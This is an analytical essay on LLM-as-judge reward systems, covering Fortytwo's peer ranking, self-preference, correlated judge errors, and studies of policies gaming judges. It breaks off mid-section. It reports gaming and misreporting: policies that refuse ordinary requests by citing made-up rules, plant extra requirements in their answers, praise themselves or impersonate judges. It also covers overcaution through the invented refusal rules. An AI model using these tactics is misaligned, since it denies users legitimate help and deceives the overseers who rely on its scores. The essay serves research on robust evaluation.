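When there are N answers, each node draws up to 3N random pairs from the answers of other nodes. The random seed combines the node's identifier with the latest state of a blockchain, a shared public record, so nobody can predict the pairs but anyone can check them afterwards. For each pair, the node picks the better answer and writes 50 to 100 tokens of reasons. Every answer carries its author's cryptographic signature, so the system can reject any ranking in which a node has compared its own answer. It also lowers that node's reputation.

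A Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into a score for each answer, and the highest score wins. The fit weights each comparison by the reputation of the node that made it. Reputation combines a ranking part and a generation part. After each round, the ranking part becomes

new value = β × old value + (1 − β) × share of the node's comparisons that match the final ranking

With β = 0.9, a node at 0.80 that matches the final ranking in 60% of its comparisons drops to 0.78. The generation part follows the same rule, using 1 if the node's answer wins and 0 otherwise. New nodes must first pass tests with known answers, and a node whose reputation falls too low must take them again.

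### What the developers tested

Larin and colleagues, who built the system, report that it scored 85.90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, scored 68.69% with the same models, or about 34 fewer correct answers. They describe a network of 35 nodes, but the nodes they list add up to 36: 17 running GPT-OSS 120B, 12 running GLM 4.5 and 7 running Qwen3 235B. Answering a question takes about 40 times as much compute as it would with a single model.

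They also removed parts of the system one at a time from a version that scored 84.9%. The score fell by 1.7 points (about three questions) without reputation weights, by 2.5 points with only one model doing the ranking, and by 5.3 points without written reasons. Reputation therefore explains little of the lead over majority voting. A more likely explanation is that the nodes read each answer's reasoning, so a well-argued minority answer can win.

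When a majority vote is wrong, at least one model is often right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study concludes that no method of combining answers can recover the right ones without supervision, but that conclusion is too strong if independent tests confirm Fortytwo's result.

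Larin and colleagues tested robustness by adding irrelevant text to the questions, such as a remark about a cat on the roof. Fortytwo's accuracy fell by 0.12 points, while that of five leading single models fell by an average of 6.20. Larin and colleagues describe this in their abstract as resistance to prompt injection, but a remark about a cat is not an attempt to influence the vote. In a more relevant test, accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes submitted random or hostile rankings.

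All these experiments selected among answers from existing models, and none trained a model to win the ranking. Picking the best of 36 answers is mild optimisation, about 2.6 nats by the best-of-n formula, and checking against the known answers to GPQA Diamond showed that it helped. The paper anticipates such training, suggesting that nodes might fine-tune on winning answers and adjust how they rank. The reported accuracy is weak evidence of how the system would perform after those changes.

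### Paying for agreement

Basing a node's reputation on agreement with the final consensus rewards the node for predicting that consensus, even when its own assessment is that the consensus will be wrong. Larin and colleagues claim instead that this rule gives nodes no incentive to vote strategically.

Suppose a node compares answers X and Y. It estimates an 80% chance that X is better, but a 70% chance that the other nodes will rank Y higher, perhaps because Y repeats a common misconception.

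| Vote | Chance of matching the consensus | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 80% |
| Y | 70% | 20% |

Over many such comparisons, a node that votes honestly gets a ranking reputation of about 0.3, while one that votes with the expected consensus gets about 0.7. The rule discourages honesty only when the node expects the consensus to be wrong, which is when an independent opinion would be most useful.

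The generation part of reputation also gives nodes a reason to vote against strong rivals, though they cannot vote for their own answers. Doing so somewhat lowers a node's agreement with the consensus, and one vote among 36 has little effect, so the tactic mainly helps groups that cooperate. To detect them, Fortytwo records how often each node places another's answers in the top half. With 36 nodes, the expected rate under random ranking is 51%, and the usual threshold for suspicion is 1.2 times that, or 62%. But a node might reach 70% just by writing good answers. Its supporters' honest votes would then cut the relevant reputation weight by 56%, at the lower end of the paper's typical penalties.

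Reputation can also strengthen a shared bias when nobody votes strategically. Suppose six of ten nodes favour technical jargon and four do not, so the groups disagree on half of all comparisons and the six always prevail. The six nodes' ranking reputation tends towards 1 and the other four's towards 0.5. If voting weight depended only on this part of reputation, the majority's share would rise from 60% to 75%. The same process would improve the ranking if the six were right, but agreement with the consensus doesn't show whether they are.

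### When everyone gives the same uninformative vote

Economists and computer scientists have long studied how to reward honest reports that nobody can check. One approach, peer prediction, uses each person's report to predict other people's reports and pays that person according to how good the prediction is (*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, 2016). Honest reporting can then be an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy.

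Other equilibria usually exist. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) describe uninformative equilibria, in which everyone gives the same fixed report whatever they know. They add that the honest equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest expected payment.

A simple version of Fortytwo's rule has the same problem. Suppose many nodes vote honestly and each independently identifies the better answer 75% of the time. The consensus is then almost always right, and each node matches it about 75% of the time. If every node instead votes for the longer answer, each matches the consensus every time. A single node that returned to honest voting would match the consensus only when it judged the longer answer to be better, so it would lose reputation.

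Researchers have designed payments that favour honest reports over uninformative ones. Kong and colleagues show that when reports have two possible values, a small change to peer prediction can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes an earlier mechanism in which honesty pays more than uninformative reporting if there are many similar questions. The mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) cannot remove the uninformative equilibrium, but makes it pay essentially nothing.

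*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models. An expert model estimates the probability of a second model's answer, with and without seeing the first model's answer. The first model earns

ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer)

If the first answer raises the probability of the second from 50% to 75%, it scores ln 0.75 − ln 0.50, or 0.41. If every model always gives the same answer, the expert can already predict it, and the score is zero. Fortytwo's rule does not include this subtraction. Even with it, the score can reward a shared mistake, because one model's unexpected error may help to predict the same error in another.

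These theories assume that participants try to maximise their payments, but an ordinary language model in a node does not. In Fortytwo, the incentive acts mainly on the operators, because they choose, prompt and fine-tune the models and receive larger rewards when they have a better reputation.

### Do judges favour their own model's text?

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by subtracting a gold judgement of the answer's quality from the score the model gives it.

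In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) instead compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. Moving up one position means beating one more of the seven rival answers, so this bias raises an answer's win rate with its own model by about 17 percentage points. All eight models showed the bias, including those that wrote some of the weakest answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

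The size of the self-preference bias varies between judges. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90% on the Arena Hard benchmark, so some models underrated their own answers relative to other judges.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured self-preference has little to do with authorship. A model that gets a question wrong is often also bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which is right. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were almost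 equal, at about 35%. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. The remainder was larger for some of the bigger models, but most of the 16 models tested are now old.

The two studies answer different questions. Ansari and colleagues hold the quality of the answer fixed, but their measure can't show whether the model or the outside judges ranked it correctly. It also counts agreement with an answer's content as self-preference. A model that wrongly classes a drug as safe will recommend it and will also favour other answers that do. Roytburg and colleagues' control removes much of this effect, because the judge often favours another model's wrong answer for the same reason. Both self-preference and this kind of agreement harm peer ranking, because the judge misses the mistake either way.

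Fortytwo's ban on self-comparison removes only a small part of the problem. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' study were given unlabelled answers, so a judge should favour an answer from another node running the same model about as much as its own. In Fortytwo's test network, a GPT-OSS node skips its own answer but can vote for 16 others from GPT-OSS. When a GPT-OSS answer is compared with a Qwen3 answer, the 34 eligible judges include 16 running GPT-OSS and 6 running Qwen3. If each favoured its own model's text by 17 percentage points, the GPT-OSS answer would gain about 5 points with equal voting weights, because more nodes run that model. Larin and colleagues did not report testing for this effect.

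### Why shared errors survive a vote

Pooling votes cancels errors that point in different directions. If 35 judges each independently pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, the majority is right about 89% of the time. But if a plausible misconception in the worse answer lowers each judge's chance of picking the better one to 40%, the majority is right only about 11% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further.

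Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5 independent judges. As more judges are added, the effective number approaches one divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than five. The effective number describes how uncertain the panel's average error rate is, but it does not predict how often the majority is right.

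More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel had an effective size of only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than each model alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that its nine judges had an effective size of 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

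Judges also tend to accept answers containing mistakes they would make themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underestimates the accuracy of stronger ones. In a peer-ranked network, an unusually capable node could therefore lose votes for being right where the others are wrong.

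### What the safeguards can detect

Using several kinds of judge can expose a bias that only some of them have, because their votes will differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a consensus between models becomes more accurate as their errors become less correlated, though the mistakes they share set a minimum error rate. But choosing models from different companies may not reduce the correlation much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between leading models and small open ones, it was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*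 (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of grading model, so even changing the type of judge may not help.

Hiding authorship stops judges from favouring a name, and comparing labelled with unlabelled rankings shows how much names matter. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing names reduced self-preference, but by only 0.09 positions. *UDA* reports that revealing names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in smaller ones. Even with names hidden, the text can reveal its author. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them.

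Only questions with known answers can reveal an error that every judge makes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method, and in some tests they used 100 labelled examples. Questions with known answers can also change the incentive to follow the crowd if nodes can't recognise them and the system rewards correct votes on them. In the earlier example, honest voting earns a higher reward only if these questions make up over 40% of all questions. If they make up 5%, each must count about 13 times as much as an ordinary question. Fortytwo uses known answers mainly to admit or readmit nodes, so they do little to correct the incentive in ordinary rounds. Questions with known answers also can't cover tasks where experts disagree about the right answer, and a node may learn to behave well only on questions that look like tests.

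The missing experiment is to train the nodes on the rewards that Fortytwo offers. One group of models would learn to write answers that win the ranking, and another would learn to cast votes that earn reputation. Researchers would track accuracy on a separate set of questions with known answers, and repeat the training with different mixes of judges and different shares of calibration questions. If agreement among the nodes rose while accuracy fell, the models would have learned to win one another's votes with less accurate answers.

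## Policies trained to satisfy a language-model judge

Researchers have run a simpler version of this experiment, in which one policy trains on the verdicts of one language-model judge. One proposal for making such a judge harder to game is to use a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it decides. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the design that Gao and colleagues used for reward models.

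Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. It scored each response from 0 to 9 without comparing it with another response. They used about 164,000 of its judgements to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and score, and were then trained with GRPO, with rewards for scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train small chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

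Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising.

The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

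| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking criteria by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation step | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation step | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation step | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that led to a fall in gold scores. A test on a fixed set of ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will handle the unusual responses that a policy learns to write. The amount of reasoning mattered more than agreement. Policies gamed an 8-billion-parameter judge more severely if it reasoned for about 43 tokens than if it reasoned for about 200, and neither judge led to gold scores as high as one that reasoned for about 980.

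### A top score for refusing to answer

The rising gold scores did not reflect better responses. Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that the policy consistently declined ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, cited a made-up rule against them, and added text praising the refusal. In the example they print, the gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The judge was already instructed to treat responses written to manipulate it as very poor, and several stricter versions of those instructions did not help. The policies' gold scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies discovered effective strategies at about that point.

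In Gao and colleagues' simulations, a falling gold score revealed over-optimisation. Here the gold score did not fall, because the training judge and the gold judge shared a weakness. This is probably because the reasoning judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, including its mistakes, while the non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the gold score fell when the reasoning judges were trained without the imitation step.

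They also trained a Llama policy on rankings, using round-robin win rates from an 8-billion-parameter pairwise reasoning judge as rewards. This took about six times as long as training on single scores. The result was similar. The policy did well under the gold judge, while one trained on a non-reasoning pairwise judge showed severe gaming.

Both Llama policies were then tested on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The scores below are win rates adjusted for length and formatting.

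| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained on rankings | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The last row shows what a much larger model from the same family scores without gaming the judge. The two small policies had never trained against GPT-4.1, so the text they learned to write for one judge also worked on another that had different instructions and came from a different generation of models.

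The policy trained on rankings used a different tactic. It answered the request, then added text that seemed to end the response and restated the request with extra requirements, all of which its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked the rival response down for not meeting them. Because the judge compared responses, the policy could also win by lowering the judge's rating of the other response.

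### Counting the wrong answers that pass

Liu and colleagues had to read responses to discover that the gold score was false. When a task has a known right answer, researchers can instead count how often the judge approves a wrong one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school maths problems and judge their own answers right or wrong. Zhou then used DPO to train each model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Neither the policy nor the judge saw the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure accuracy.

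When a 4-billion-parameter model was rewarded for answers the judge accepted, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The judge's reward, rather than DPO alone, therefore caused the gap to widen.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou had told the model to answer without step-by-step reasoning. This was deliberate. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

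approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, which gives a gap of 51 points. Training raised the gap to about 74 points, close to the maximum of 79. When the policy could reason step by step, it started with an accuracy of about 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy mostly fails.

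The errors also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three families of models to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, as with panels of judges. Training the policy on the three judges' joint verdict raised the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers.

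Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no statistically detectable change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, neither rate rose. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a single training run without these increases is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

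### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer independently and reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, while the policy's answer was still visible. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. That test used only 128 questions, but a stricter version on the full set of 1,319 test questions gave nearly the same result. In that version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

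A judge that only looks for faults in an answer will accept any mistake that seems plausible. If the judge commits to its own answer first, it accepts a wrong one only when it has made the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, provided that the policy's answer has not influenced it. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. The observed rate is lower because two solvers that are both wrong often arrive at different numbers. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers therefore cannot have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

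Extra thinking may account for part of the improvement, because in the Gemma experiment the judge that solved problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. But the judge also remained reliable in training. When Zhou used the stricter version as the reward for the Qwen3 policy, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy learned little from this more reliable reward, and its accuracy stayed roughly flat.

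Having the judge answer first needs a judge that can do the task. In a programming test, Zhou used a judge's verdicts to pick the best of 16 programs, then compared how often the judge approved the picks with how often they passed hidden tests. Answering first cut the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, which usually wrote wrong programs itself. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

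A judge's own answer also protects it only if the policy cannot influence that answer. Arena-Hard-V2's instructions for hard prompts already tell GPT-4.1 to answer the question before judging. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 instead answered an altered request that the policy had planted in its response, then found that the policy's answer matched its own. Zhou's judge resisted wrong answers that it could see, but the policy had not trained against a judge that answers first with the response visible, so hiding the response until the judge has answered is safer.

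### Which flaw a policy finds first

Most judges have several flaws, and a developer may want to know which one matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that see the right answer and decide whether a response to a maths problem matches it. Even these judges sometimes accept a response with no answer in it, such as one made up only of symbols or one that merely claims to be correct. Lyu and colleagues took 14 known patterns of this kind and calculated an exposure score for each:

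exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes the judge half the time is rewarded about 5 times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so the first pattern is initially reinforced much more often, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

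The policy exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which covered seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited once the share of outputs that were wrong, used the flaw and still passed had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take hold. Patterns rose sharply after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. At a constant 5 rewards per step, a pattern reaches 400 rewards in 80 steps, while at 0.7 per step it needs about 570, more than the 300 steps in each run.

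A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had trained further to check answers. It was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The extra training had made it more likely to accept certain empty responses.

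These results come from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, in which Lyu and colleagues had planted the flaws. Without planting, the policy produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for any pattern to spread. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on a set of examples in which all 14 patterns appeared at different rates, together covering about a quarter of the set. In six more runs they planted two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six. In four other runs, where a rule blocked one pattern, it correctly predicted the winner in three.

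An exposure score can cover only flaws that someone has thought to list. The invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment would probably not have been on such a list, and they became common only late in a much longer training run. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw, and in several runs another pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it.

### Why hard prompts are riskier

Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of experiments that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. The starting policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy one in five to seven. The policy exploited a flaw by giving empty responses on the hard problems in 7 of the 12 pairs, and never did so on the easy ones. The judges accepted these responses equally often on both sets, so acceptance rates can't explain the difference.

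GRPO rewards a response for exceeding the average of its group, and on hard problems that average is low. If q is the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. As a result, a successful trick was worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

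Whether training reinforces a trick can also depend on how difficult the problems are. A trick that passes half the time becomes more common if honest attempts pass a fifth of the time, but disappears if they pass two thirds of the time. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which might explain some of the result. But Zhou's experiments also suggest that difficulty matters, since approval exceeded accuracy most where the policy was usually wrong.

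### Gaming a rubric

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made gaming of such judges measurable by adding a known bias. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and its score served as the clean measure of quality. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They used GRPO to train a policy with 4 billion parameters on instruction-following and medical tasks, with one bias at a time.

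Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations. The odds ratio in the table shows how strongly the feature was associated with doing well on the clean score during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that responses with the feature were more likely to do well.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
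| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The bonus was the same size for every feature, so the differences in timing come mainly from the policy and the task. Policies found a feature sooner when it tended to appear in responses that were good anyway, because ordinary training had already made it more common. Two combinations showed no gaming, blessings in instruction-following and the fixed format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because the policy rarely produced those features. That agrees with the exposure score, although there are only six data points.

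Policies that learned to praise themselves did worse on tests in the same field, but not always on other tests. The policy that learned self-praise on medical tasks scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following scored 10.5 and its counterpart trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have preferred the gamed model.

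Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point at which gaming began. It is given the responses, the rubric and the total score, but not the clean score. Over the six runs, the best version's estimate was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read each step's responses in isolation, missed three of the six cases. A single self-congratulating answer looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when early responses are compared with late ones.

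### From verdicts to rankings

Of these experiments, only Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiment trained a policy on rankings. Their main experiment used scores from 0 to 9, Wang and colleagues used rubric scores, and Zhou and Lyu and colleagues used pass/fail verdicts.

Exposure should matter in the same way with rankings, because training on them also reinforces only what the policy produces and the judge favours. A trick would then spread if it beat the policy's other responses more than 50% of the time. Difficulty may matter less. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the first-placed response in a full ranking has the same advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Difficulty would matter only if the trick won more often against poor answers than against good ones, which is plausible but untested here. Having the judge answer the problem first carries over only partly.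 A judge with its own solution can prefer the response that matches it, but has no basis for choosing when both match or neither does.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which means training on a model's judgements. They showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy gamed this reward faster than a reward based on verdicts on single solutions, even though seeing a right answer next to a wrong one could expose the error. The gaming was faster because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. The test was preliminary, but it used the same total number of judgements for both methods.

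### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues had more success with a different kind of contest, debate training, in which one copy of a model solves the problem and a second copy reads the solution and writes a critique. A weaker judge then reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The copies share weights, so a single model learns both roles. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge started out about as good at the problems as the policy, but the policy soon overtook it.

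They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 87% and its MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is still 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20 because it now barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

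Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the 72.6% peak and that result. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

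Two solutions also competed in the pairwise test, and gaming got faster, so competition alone does not explain the benefit. In that test, each solution could win by being more persuasive, and neither contained any information about the other's mistakes. A critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, and pointing to a real error often achieves this. Suppose a trick raises the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 20% to 80%. If the critic then exposes the error in three quarters of the wrong answers the judge would have accepted, acceptance falls back to 20% and the policy gains nothing from the trick. The critic also has to keep up with new tricks. When Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not train, the results were no better than with no critic.

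However, the critic receives the same reward for getting a right answer rejected as for getting a wrong one rejected. Late in training, it rarely accepted a solution as correct, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. Debate therefore depends on true objections persuading the judge more than false ones do. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly compensated for the weaker judge.

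Slower training may also account for some of the stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had undergone less optimisation after the same number of steps. A run without a critic at the same lower rate would separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

The contest also needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early tests without one, the critic wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, debate training would by default teach the players to game the judge. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to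 mislead the judge with spurious objections. In that study, the policy could already solve most of the problems before training, so the critic had fewer real errors to find.

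## Length and formatting as routes to a higher preference score

Length is the best-studied feature that can raise a preference score without improving the response. Headings, lists and bold type can have the same effect. Reward models learn to score these features highly because they often accompany good answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the judge favoured long ones.

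### How a by-product of quality becomes a target

Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers to medical questions, and one answer in each pair is longer than the other. The judges care only about completeness and pick the more complete answer 90% of the time.

| More complete answer | Pairs | Wins for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 60 | 54 |
| Neither | 30 | 15 |
| The shorter one | 10 | 1 |
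| Total | 100 | 70 |

Suppose the longer of two answers wins 70% of comparisons, but only because it is usually more complete. When two answers are equally complete, the longer one wins half the time. A reward model that measured completeness accurately would give length no weight. A model that could detect only length would score the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher to fit the 70% win rate. Real reward models fall somewhere in between, because length is much easier to detect than completeness.

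If the longer answers typically have 100 extra words, a policy trained on the length-only score can gain 0.85 points by adding 100 words of repetition. Under the closed-form optimum with β = 0.1, the padded answer's probability relative to the original rises by a factor of about 4,800. Adding 100 words of missing information would gain the same reward, but the policy would need to have learned that information. As padding spreads, length stops being evidence of completeness, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart. More careful judges would not solve the problem, because the judges in this example have no bias towards length.

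### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer responses. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences between dialogue responses (RLCD).

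Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. If long responses always score 1 and short ones 0, a policy can raise its average reward by writing more long responses, but the average within each band stays the same. They therefore counted only the gains within bands as improvement unrelated to length.

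They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The win rates below are measured against the model before reinforcement learning.

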